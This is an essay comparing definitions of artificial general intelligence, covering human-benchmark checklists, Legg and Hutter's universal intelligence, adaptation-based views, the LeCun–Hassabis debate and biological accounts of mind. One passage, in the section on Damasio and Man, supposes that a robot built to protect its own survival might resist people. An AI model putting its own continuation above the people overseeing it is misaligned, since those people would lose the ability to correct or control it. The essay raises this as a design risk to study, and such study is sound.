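The scores give some reason to think that abilities found together in people can occur separately in machines. A person who can solve calculus problems must be able to store long-term memories, because people have to learn calculus. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for memory storage, because it learned mathematics during training and stopped learning in any lasting way once training ended. Examiners can safely take one ability as a sign of another when they test people, but they have to check each ability separately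 in machines. This is a reason not to treat the human pattern as a guide to how machines work, but it is also a reason to test machines across a wide list of domains.

Three of the ten domains concern memory, so 30% of the score depends on distinctions drawn from human memory. In Google DeepMind's framework, Burnell and colleagues avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term because those mechanisms are specific to humans and may not apply to AI. They instead ask how well a system keeps track of information over time, by whatever means.

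Jolakoski and colleagues tested how much such choices affected their results. For a model of how AI might affect human thinking, they reduced the ten domains to two: fluid intelligence, which is reasoning about new problems, and crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill. GPT-5 scored 66% for crystallised intelligence when they included both long-term memory domains, and 96.7% when they left them out. Including or excluding vision and hearing made much less difference to their overall comparison with humans.

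*A Definition of AGI* answers this objection only in part. Its main argument for using human categories is that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. It also cites research that found strong correlations between AI systems' capabilities and the computing power used to train them, which suggests that machine abilities tend to improve together. But models trained with more computing power could get better at everything without their abilities falling into the same ten groups as human abilities.

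The paper's point about workarounds is a better reply, at least for memory. An assistant that forgets everything it learned last week will do badly at a job that takes a month, whether or not it has anything like a human memory system. This is a reason to require memory in a general system, but not to split it into three domains or give them a combined weight of 30%.

The definition would have another weakness even if its ten domains suited machines perfectly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that the definition requires a system to cover the ten domains but not to cope with new conditions, which is a different ability. It also leaves unclear whether a system passes if it performs well only when prompted, whereas an able adult usually notices what needs doing without being asked.

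### Google DeepMind's frameworks

Google DeepMind has published two frameworks that fit the cognitive view, though the later one is less strict about leaving out the body. *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues presented in 2023, also sets physical tasks aside. It rates a system on performance and on generality, the range of tasks it can handle, and uses human percentiles to define the levels of performance. A superb chess program would rate very high for performance and very low for generality. The framework therefore treats AGI as a matter of degree, with no single threshold.

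Burnell and colleagues developed the idea in 2026 by asking which abilities a general system would need. They identified ten faculties, eight of them basic: perception, generation (producing outputs such as speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

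In their method, testers give an AI system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using questions its developers have not seen. The testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentages with no overall total, which avoids the problem of averaging across faculties. For example, a system might beat 99% of people at reasoning and 20% at social cognition. In their view, a system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness that would probably show up in real work.

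The human sample improves on the 2025 definition, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard and leaves graders to decide how well such a person would perform. But the tests are not ready. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and they announced the framework in March 2026 together with a public competition to build new tests.

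The two cognitive lists also differ in how they treat abilities that depend on hardware. Hendrycks and his co-authors give speed a tenth of the score. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it but do not make it a faculty, because a system's speed depends partly on its chips and network connection. They do, however, include motor control, the ability to control a body or robotic actuators, under generation, along with writing, speaking and operating a computer. They only mention touch, smell and the sense of temperature, which they say could help a machine with cooking or manufacturing but whose importance for intelligence is unclear.

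Because the framework lists motor control as an ability, it is unclear whether a system without a robot body could match people on all ten faculties. That depends on how testers combine the abilities within each faculty, and the framework allows several methods. If they took a simple average, a model that wrote and spoke very well could beat most people at generation even if it had no motor control. If they required a reasonable score on every ability, the model would need a body to control, and this cognitive standard would be close to the one that includes physical skill.

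## The view that general intelligence should not be measured against humans

Cognitive definitions of AGI leave out the human body but still use the human mind as the standard. Some researchers would drop that standard too. They argue that comparing a machine with people measures how much it resembles one species, and that a definition of general intelligence should apply equally to a dog, a chess program or a machine with senses no animal has.

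### Problems with the human yardstick

Intelligence tests designed for people rely on facts about people that may not be true of machines. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that some of these tests include memory and arithmetic tasks that are trivial for a computer. An IQ score only shows how someone compares with other people, which makes it a poor scale for machines that may differ from one another by many orders of magnitude. IQ tests are also designed on the assumption that no test-taker is merely a collection of tricks for answering IQ questions. A computer that was such a collection could earn a respectable score while being almost useless at anything else.

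Turing's conversation test can penalise ability, because a machine has to hide its speed at arithmetic and fake typing errors to pass as human. At least one person has been taken for a machine in the test, and a judge explained that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

It is also unclear which humans should set the standard. Majumdar (2026) objects in *The Relativity of AGI* that people differ in upbringing, education and access to tools, and that nobody has settled which tasks to compare them on. Google DeepMind's framework addresses much of this by testing a representative sample of adults. But even a precise adult average could be a poor measure of generality. Majumdar argues that human competence is itself adapted to a narrow range of tasks, which is why people fail at large-scale arithmetic that any computer can do.

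*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the assumption that AI will progress in a straight line from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. A machine can be far above people at some things and far below them at others. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. If machines stay that uneven, there may be no stage at which they are human-level overall.

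Defenders of the human standard can reply that people are the clearest known case of general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes a similar argument that contrasts humans with a pocket calculator and holds that people can recognise clear cases without knowing exactly where the boundary lies. This is a good reason to distrust any definition under which humans are not intelligent, but a weaker reason to use humans as the unit of measurement. A clear example of a property need not be the unit for measuring it, just as surveyors measure height in metres even though Mount Everest is a clear example of a high mountain.

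### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter tried to create a measure of intelligence that doesn't use humans as the standard. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

An agent is anything that receives signals and chooses actions, including a person pressing buttons. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent earns a dollar for correctly guessing whether there will be zero, one or two heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were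 biased and change its guess. Psychologists train rats similarly, using food as the reward, because they can't tell a rat what the task is.

The universal intelligence of an agent is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is its score.
- $\mu$ is an environment. $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
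- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight the environment gets in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose there were only two environments, one needing 5 bits to describe and the other 15. An agent that earned 0.9 in the simple one and 0.1 in the complex one would score about 0.028, while an agent with those results swapped would score about 0.003. Success in simple environments therefore counts for much more, although there are infinitely many complex ones.

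Legg and Hutter needed some unequal weighting, because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. They gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 next. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, so people already score higher on these tests by using Occam's razor.

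This measure ranks some machines differently than an ordinary comparison with people would. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude learning program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed would score higher. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, favours the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

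Legg and Hutter did not know how humans would score on their measure of intelligence, and wondered whether people would do much better than some learning algorithms. They noted that much of the human brain processes information from the sense organs, which makes it "quite specialised". Their point concerns perception, not the regulation of the body. They treat the brain's sensory work as evidence that human intelligence is not very general, whereas people who want to leave parts of the brain out of the standard for AGI treat its sensory and bodily work as extra work that general intelligence doesn't require.

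### Why nobody can calculate the score

No computer can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every environment. To prove that a 100-bit program is the shortest description of something, a computer would have to rule out every shorter program. Some shorter programs run for a very long time, and Turing showed that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. AIXI also depends on Kolmogorov complexity, so no computer can run it either.

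Researchers can approximate the score by generating a large sample of environments as short random programs, running the agent in each and weighting the results by program length. They can also replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that counts running time as well as length, so that a program that never stops no longer blocks the calculation. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on turning the definition into a practical test. Legg and Hutter had compared their definition to that of a random sequence, which mathematicians define as having no regularities of any kind, although no one can check a sequence for all of them.

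A more serious difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes each environment's complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But an environment's weight halves with each extra bit, so if its description grows from 20 bits to 120, its weight falls by a factor of about $10^{30}$. Someone who wanted Deep Blue to do well could give chess a large weight by inventing a language in which a single symbol means "the game of chess". Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, cites a proof that the right choice of language can make any software agent optimal on this measure.

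Legg and Hutter recommended using only very simple languages, and expected the choice among them to make little difference to highly capable agents. They admitted that no one had found an elegant solution. Their measure therefore replaces a bias towards human tasks with a bias towards tasks that have short descriptions in the chosen language. This is an improvement in one respect, because everyone can see which language was chosen.

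Some critics also reject the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Simplicity is a reasonable guide when an agent has to guess what kind of environment it is in, but that doesn't mean simple environments matter most. Treating a patient or running a farm takes many more bits to describe than the coin game, yet few people would be interested in a machine that could do only the coin game.

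Majumdar argues that generality always depends on the choice of tasks, how often each occurs, what counts as success, and how much time, memory and data the agent may use. Universal intelligence specifies the first three but sets no limit on computing resources, which is the main complaint of researchers who define intelligence as adaptation.

### Definitions based on adaptation

In theory, a machine could look up its answers in a gigantic table listing the best response to every situation it could meet. It would get a very high universal intelligence score without working anything out. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care only about how well a system performs, whether it uses a clever algorithm or a lookup table.

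The AI researcher Pei Wang would not count such a machine as intelligent. As Legg and Hutter quote him, Wang defined intelligence in 1995 as an information-processing agent's ability to adapt to its environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". On this definition, intelligence is partly for dealing with a shortage of time and information, so an agent that already had every answer would have nothing to adapt to. Wang's reasoning system, NARS, follows the same principle by drawing conclusions from incomplete evidence in real time and revising them as more arrives.

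Legg and Hutter thought the definition's mention of limited resources was either unnecessary or wrong. If every real system has limited resources, the definition need not say so. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines using it were intelligent just because they had more resources than they needed. They added that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

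The rat example is an objection to scoring intelligence per gram of brain, which Wang's definition doesn't do. The definition concerns what a system does when it lacks the information or time to find the best answer. This matters in practice because a machine that relied on the lookup table couldn't recover once its environment changed in a way the table didn't cover.

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a more measurable account of adaptation in 2019. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes his definition of intelligence as a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. It accounts for what the system had built in, how much experience it received and how far the new tasks differed from that experience. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games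 and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, provided its makers had not given it a library of openings. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles, whose successor Fourati cited, to test this kind of learning.

Legg and Hutter's measure also rewards fast learning, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards while it learns. But it would not penalise the second program for having played ten million games before the test. Chollet's correction for prior experience is especially useful for language models, whose training may have included something very similar to the test.

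Chollet still thought researchers should benchmark AI against human intelligence, though he accepted that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Bennett describes Chollet's AGI as a system that can generalise and acquire new skills at least as well as a human.

Bennett objects to any measure of the intelligence of software alone, because the same program can succeed on one machine and fail on another. Bennett writes the outcome as $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, where $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ is the hardware that turns it into behaviour and $f_3$ is the environment, including the people who judge whether the behaviour succeeded. Changing $f_2$ or $f_3$ can change the outcome even when the software stays the same. Bennett calls ignoring this "computational dualism", after Descartes's idea of a mind that acts on the body through the pineal gland.

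This makes the body part of the definition of intelligence again, but in a much weaker sense than a biologist would mean. The body doesn't need hunger or a heartbeat, but it has to shape what the system can do. Any hardware that connects a program to the world counts as a body, including a computer in a rack.

Bennett's alternative compares whole systems by the tasks they can complete. System A is more adaptable than system B if A can complete every task that B can, and more. Bennett defines an AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It must choose which questions to pursue, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against acting on what it already has.

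The comparison is so strict that it often cannot rank one agent above another. A bat can catch insects in the dark by echolocation and a person can do algebra, so neither can complete all the other's tasks and neither ranks higher. A machine that beat a human scientist at everything except tying shoelaces would not rank above the scientist either. In practice, someone would have to decide which tasks count.

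Humans also reappear in this definition as the threshold for AGI. Legg and Hutter defined a measure of intelligence that doesn't mention people, but they set no threshold for AGI. Deciding whether AGI has arrived requires one, and human performance is the threshold people care about. Legg himself later helped write both of Google DeepMind's human-based frameworks, and in December 2025 he forecast that "minimal AGI", which could handle many human cognitive tasks, might arrive by 2028.

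### LeCun and Hassabis

In the same month, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general at all. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that humans are highly specialised and only feel general. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange.

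LeCun had objected to the term "AGI" for years. In a talk in Paris, discussed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called it a misnomer for the same reason. His favourite example is chess. Playing well means examining a huge number of possible continuations, and people don't have the memory for it. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he asks how humans could have general intelligence when a $30 gadget can beat them. Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors write that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best human player ever, is not good at chess by the standard of computers.

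Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general", because in theory a system with such an architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. He was impressed that people had invented the game, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

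The chess example shows that people can be poor at a task compared with a machine, but not that they can't learn it, and millions have learned chess. Legg and Hutter had used chess to make almost the opposite point. If someone changed the rules, they argued, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it. LeCun was describing the level of human ability and Hassabis its range, and both described chess accurately.

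They disagreed less about the technology of the time. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, both said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" it.

### Counting what a brain can compute

LeCun made a more mathematical argument in an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. Suppose each fibre is either on or off at any moment, so the brain receives about a million bits from one eye. A simple visual task, such as deciding whether a picture contains a cat, assigns yes or no to every possible pattern of those bits. LeCun asked how many such tasks there are and how many of them a visual cortex could perform.

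The number grows very quickly. Two fibres have four possible patterns, and there are $2^4 = 16$ ways to assign yes or no to four patterns. Three fibres have eight patterns and 256 possible tasks. A million fibres have $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ patterns, or about $10^{301{,}030}$, so the number of tasks is

$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 2^{10^{301{,}030}}$$

In the interview, LeCun understated his argument by mistakenly giving the number of patterns, $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, as the number of tasks.

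LeCun said only that the visual cortex could perform a "tiny sliver" of these tasks, but a simple calculation gives a generous upper limit for the whole brain. If a brain has 100 trillion synapses and each takes 32 bits to describe, a complete description of the wiring takes $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ bits, so there are at most $2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}$ different brains of this kind. Even if each performed a different task, together they would cover almost none of the possible tasks. Allowing a thousand times as many bits per synapse would make no noticeable difference.

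The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every finite machine. If every atom in the observable universe stored one bit, the resulting computer would have about $10^{80}$ bits and could take at most $2^{10^{80}}$ forms. That is also a negligible fraction of $2^{10^{301{,}030}}$, so by this count the computer is ridiculously specialised too. The argument can't show that humans are more specialised than an AI system, or that a less specialised machine is possible.

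Nearly all of the tasks are also impossible to learn. The only way to describe a typical one is to list the right answer for each of the $10^{301{,}030}$ patterns, because fewer than one list in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. In such a list, the answers a learner has already seen don't help predict the rest. Someone who looked at ten pictures a second for 80 years would see about 25 billion of them and still have to guess the answer to the next new one. Failing at such tasks doesn't show a lack of intelligence, because no learner could do better.

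LeCun anticipated part of this objection. He said people think they are general because they can't imagine the tasks they are unable to grasp. He gave the example of a gas, which people describe by its pressure and temperature while ignoring the motion of each molecule. There might be strong patterns in that motion that human brains are not built to notice. If so, there could be learnable tasks that humans would never think to try. But this doesn't answer the objection to the count, because it is a mathematical fact that most of the counted tasks have no short description, whether or not humans can imagine them.

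LeCun's case is much better supported by another thought experiment in the interview, in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, which works because neighbouring points in a scene usually belong to the same object. After the operation, signals from neighbouring points would arrive in distant parts of the cortex.

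This task has plenty of structure. Describing the new order of the fibres would take about 18.5 million bits, roughly the size of a digital photograph, and everything else about the visual world would stay the same. A learning program with no built-in assumptions about which inputs were neighbours would learn the scrambled version as easily as the normal one. It would probably learn the normal one more slowly than a brain does, because it would have to discover patterns that are already built into the brain's wiring. No one has done the experiment on a child, but if LeCun is right about the result, it would show that human vision is specialised in an important sense, though it would be weaker evidence about the kind of thinking that produced chess and the 747.

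### What a Turing machine can learn

Hassabis's appeal to theory is also problematic because the property it relies on is too common to be what makes brains special. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any calculation a program can specify. A patient person with a rule book and endless paper could do the same. So could a home computer from the 1980s if someone kept adding memory, but no one thinks those computers were generally intelligent.

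Hassabis was talking about learning, which is harder than carrying out instructions because the learner has to find the program from examples. No single learning program can learn every computable pattern. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, we can build a sequence by always writing down the opposite of its prediction. A computer can produce this sequence by running the program, so the sequence is computable, but the program gets every digit wrong. Read literally, Hassabis's claim is therefore too strong for any one learner that works like a computer program, even with unlimited resources.

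A learner can avoid this trap by considering only patterns that a program can produce within a set time. It can then try every possible program, shortest first, until one matches the examples. But if the right program is 1,000 bits long, the equivalent of 125 characters of text, there are roughly $10^{301}$ programs of that length. A computer that tested a billion billion programs every second would need around $10^{275}$ years. People learn much more complicated things within hours, so their success must depend on good assumptions about which patterns to expect.

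Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors replied similarly. They doubted that brains are even approximately Turing machines, but argued that if brains were, people could still handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite. They also denied confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, because in their view humans have neither.

Hassabis's remark about invention is more persuasive than his theory. People can design aircraft, although evolution did not select them for it. Goldfeder and his co-authors hold that humans adapt very well to tasks that mattered in evolution and cannot adapt to many others "at a high level". Aircraft design is hard to fit into the first group. They could say that it draws on older skills such as planning and spatial reasoning, but the ability to reuse skills so far from their original purpose is a large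 part of what people mean by general intelligence.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and his co-authors want AI researchers to replace the goal of AGI with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. It would not need these skills at the start, and researchers would measure progress by how quickly it acquired new ones.

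They arrive at this by testing whether other definitions are consistent and set an achievable goal towards which researchers can measure progress. They reject the definition by Hendrycks and his co-authors as inconsistent because it calls human abilities general. They reject OpenAI's as unmeasurable because the list of economically valuable tasks keeps growing. They consider universal intelligence unachievable because no finite system could be strong in every computable environment.

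That last criticism is unfair to Legg and Hutter, who proposed a scale without requiring any system to reach the top. The criticism partly rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method beats any other on average when all possible problems count equally. Legg and Hutter had already pointed out that problems don't count equally on their scale. Goldfeder and his co-authors add that a system dividing a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. But tasks often share structure, so what a system learns from one can help with many others.

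The argument for specialisation is stronger when the number of tasks is finite. Training a model on several tasks at once can make it worse at some of them, and AlphaFold predicted protein structures so well partly because its makers designed it only for that task. Goldfeder and his co-authors conclude that the same AI shouldn't both predict protein structures and fold laundry. They would build specialists and combine them where necessary. However, general-purpose language models have become excellent at mathematics, so breadth does not always harm performance as much as this argument implies.

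The proposal also does not seem to avoid generality. A single system that could learn any task humans can do would be more general than any person and close to what Hassabis meant by "general". If SAI can instead be a collection of specialized systems, someone has to build each new one, so the speed of learning depends partly on the engineers.

Researchers could measure learning speed in hours, examples or units of energy, and each measure might rank a different system first. A model already trained on hundreds of board games would learn a new one quickly, while a better learner starting from nothing would look slow. Chollet's definition corrects for such head starts, but the SAI measure, as Goldfeder and his co-authors state it, does not. Someone must also choose the tasks. The SAI definition includes tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility". This restriction is meant to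 exclude an infinite number of pointless tasks, but Goldfeder and his co-authors leave others to decide what utility means.

The SAI proposal criticizes human benchmarks but still uses humans as a standard. An SAI must be able to learn to outperform people at anything they can do, though it need not have mastered all of it already. This covers more tasks than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical ones. Goldfeder and his co-authors fault Hassabis for limiting AGI to cognitive tasks, which leaves out abilities such as walking, and they cite the coffee test as a sign that language alone is not enough. A system that could never learn to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would not be an SAI, even if it could learn any science faster than people.

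## The view that a mind depends on regulating a living body

None of the definitions described so far requires a machine to keep itself alive. Even the broadest human standard would accept a coffee-making robot that relied on a technician to charge it. Some neuroscientists and biologists think such a machine would lack something that minds need. Their arguments draw on five premises:

1. Brains evolved mainly to regulate bodies.
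2. Human thinking still depends on that regulation.
3. Only living things, or machines very like them, can feel.
4. General intelligence requires a system to choose its own goals and find new uses for the things around it.
5. Only a system that maintains itself, as an organism does, can do this.

People often treat three separate conclusions as one. The first, that no machine will think the way humans do, requires only the premise that human thinking depends on bodily regulation. The premise about evolution supports this but does not prove it. The second, that no machine will feel, depends on the premise that feeling requires life. The third, that no machine will be generally intelligent, depends on the last two premises, about goals and self-maintenance. Someone could therefore consistently believe that machines will never feel anything and that one will soon do every job a person can do.

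All three claims also assume that nobody will ever build a machine that regulates or maintains itself in the right way. The view's main proponents do not assume this, so their arguments apply only to current kinds of machines.

### Thinking in the human way

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist and neuroscientist at Northeastern University, argues that the brain's most important job is managing the body's energy, not thinking. *Your Brain Didn't Evolve to Think. Here's What It Does Best* traces this job to the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago, when animals began to hunt one another. An animal that chased its prey too slowly lost its meal, and one that fled from a threat that never arrived wasted energy it might need later. Barrett compares managing this energy to managing a budget. Eating and sleeping are deposits, running is a withdrawal, and the brain has to guess when to spend.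 As bodies became more complex, the handful of cells that had managed the budget evolved into brains.

Barrett connects the body to how brains work now, as well as to why they exist. In *Here’s why we’ll never be able to build a brain*, she writes that every thought, emotion and perception "includes data about the state of your body", although people don't notice it.

Her work on categories suggests a possible use for such data. A dandelion is a weed in a vegetable garden, a flower in a child's bouquet and food in a salad. It looks the same each time, so its category depends on the person's goal. In *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, Barrett and Lida propose that the brain constructs its categories to suit the situation so that it can plan actions and use energy efficiently.

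The body's role in categorisation is easier to see with fear. Quanta Magazine's *A New Framework for How the Brain Compresses Our Noisy World* (2026) describes someone running from a dog with a pounding heart, fast breathing and tense muscles. On Barrett's account, the category "fear" works like a plan for spending energy on fighting or fleeing. Barrett and Miller (2026) put energy regulation at the core of categorisation in general.

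Barrett infers that a computer that thinks, feels, sees or acts "like us" must regulate a body, "or something like a body", with many systems to keep in balance. She adds that engineers may come up with a good enough substitute. Her conclusion is milder than her article's headline, which says that nobody will ever build a brain in a computer. She also does not argue that a machine without a body could never match human performance.

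One objection is that the origin of an organ does not determine what it does now. Two of the three bones in the human middle ear evolved from jaw bones, but hearing does not depend on chewing. Brains could similarly have begun as regulators of the body and later acquired abilities that work without it. This objection defeats any argument that relies on evolution alone, but not Barrett's, because she also says that thinking involves the body today.

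That second claim needs its own evidence. A paper from Northeastern described a large brain system for allostasis and interoception, and presented allostasis as a core function of the brain. Neuroskeptic (2017), in *Is "Allostasis" The Brain's Essential Function?*, later asked how much of that paper was evidence and how much was speculation.

Even if every thought includes data about the body, thinking may not depend on that data. To show that it does, researchers would have to find that thinking suffers when bodily signals are missing. Studies of neurological patients are therefore a better test than evolutionary history.

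### Feeling

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, makes the most detailed case that only living systems can be conscious. By "conscious" he means that it feels like something to be that system. He does not insist that all living systems are conscious, or that life must be based on carbon.

Seth begins with a theory of perception he favours, called predictive processing, on which the brain constantly predicts what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the predictions that turn out wrong. It makes similar predictions about the inside of the body, but mainly to control it. For example, a prediction about blood pressure can act as a target, and the brain changes the blood pressure to meet it. Seth thinks this role in control explains why emotions feel good or bad, since they reflect how well the body is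 doing. Vision is for finding out what is in the world, so the things we see mostly just seem to be there.

He then argues that this regulation extends down to single cells. A living cell continually rebuilds its own parts and the boundary around them, a process biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. Some neurons apparently fire to clear waste left by their own metabolism. In a computer, engineers can separate the program from the machine that runs it. If a neuron's signals partly serve to keep the neuron alive, the brain may have no such separation, and therefore no program to copy onto a chip.

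The example of waste is weaker than it looks, because an artificial neuron could track the waste as a number and fire at the same moments without having any waste to clear. Seth would reply that this only simulates the process, and that a simulation usually lacks the powers of the real thing, just as a computer simulation of rain doesn't make anything wet.

*Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* answers that a simulated calculator really adds. Seth accepts that simulating a computation produces a real computation, and both sides agree that simulated rain makes nothing wet. They disagree about whether consciousness is more like rain or arithmetic, and neither example can settle that.

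Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's biological view but thinks that basing it on predictive processing is probably a mistake. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. If Kleiner is right, a machine could have them without being alive. Seth admits that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether", and in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* he calls the biological view a minority position.

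AGI could be possible even if Seth is right about consciousness. He defines intelligence by what a system can do, as Legg and Hutter did. Unlike a simulated storm, which is not wet, a simulated chess player does play chess if the simulation is good enough. Seth accepts that a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may count as intelligence, even if it works quite differently inside. He allows that some biological abilities may never be adequately simulated, but says his positive arguments apply specifically to consciousness.

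Seth's case would count against AGI only if general intelligence required consciousness. He allows that it might, noting that AI has been weak at learning from small amounts of data, adapting quickly to new situations and monitoring its own thinking, all of which seem closely connected with consciousness in people. But he also thinks engineers could reasonably expect to provide these functions in ways different enough from the brain's to keep the risk of creating consciousness low.

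In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel separates two kinds of biological view. According to one, computers of a broadly familiar design cannot achieve some crucial function or behaviour. This could be a problem for AGI as well as for machine consciousness, depending on which function is missing. Schwitzgebel finds neither kind of view entirely compelling.

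### Having something at stake

Antonio Damasio and Kingson Man, neuroscientists at the University of Southern California, connect feeling with intelligence more directly. Their paper *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) points out that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. An organism's overriding goal is to survive, which it does through homeostasis, keeping its internal states within the limits that life requires. In their view, feelings are how a mind registers whether this is going well.

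A robot whose owners keep it charged, connected and at the right temperature has no need for such feelings. Man and Damasio therefore propose making robots more vulnerable. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they suggest soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect a cut in its skin and repair it. They expect a robot concerned with its own survival to invent solutions that nobody had programmed. They also think advanced human thought developed from the need to regulate the body, so the same need might help a machine towards general intelligence.

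Man and Damasio propose this as a way to build better machines, and they treat the lack of a vulnerable body as a problem that engineers can fix. The danger is that a robot that protects itself might resist people. To address this, they would make the robot feel what others feel, so that it would find harming them unpleasant. They give robots two rules, to feel good and to feel empathy.

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried out a very simple version of the idea in *Need is All You Need*. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits while repeatedly swapping the labels. After one swap, for example, every picture of a zero counted as a nine and every nine as a zero. The digits could also change the network's learning rate, which sets how much it adjusts after each example. Digits from 5 to 9 raised the rate and digits from 0 to 4 lowered it.

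At regular intervals, such as every 100 digits, the program tested two versions of the network on recent examples, one with the changed learning rate and one without, and adopted the new rate if it gave better results. Man and his colleagues compared this network with one whose learning rate stayed fixed and one whose rate changed at random.

When the labels never changed, the fixed network was slightly more accurate than the self-regulating one. But when the labels changed about once every 100 digits, the fixed network's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-regulating network kept improving. It had raised its learning rate, which let it replace old labels with new ones sooner. The random network was erratic. Results were similar with a second set of images, which showed clothing.

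It isn't clear that vulnerability produced the improvement. A network that can raise its learning rate has an advantage over one that can't, even if it isn't vulnerable. Man and his colleagues did not compare their network with standard methods that adjust the learning rate automatically. In their published outline of the program, the effect of a digit also depends on how the network classifies it. If the network classifies a 2 as a 7, its learning rate rises as it would for a real 7, so the mistake does it no direct harm. A fairer test would include a network that tried higher and lower learning rates in the same way but without any link to the digits.

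Even if vulnerability did explain the result, the experiment would not help the case against AGI, because the network was an ordinary program regulating one number. If such a program can gain some of the benefits of having a body to look after, a machine doesn't need to be alive to have them.

### New uses for an engine block

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) go further than Barrett, Damasio or Seth and argue that AGI is impossible for any system that runs algorithms. Their argument is about affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to someone with a goal. For example, a step is an opportunity to climb, and a locked door is an obstacle to entry.

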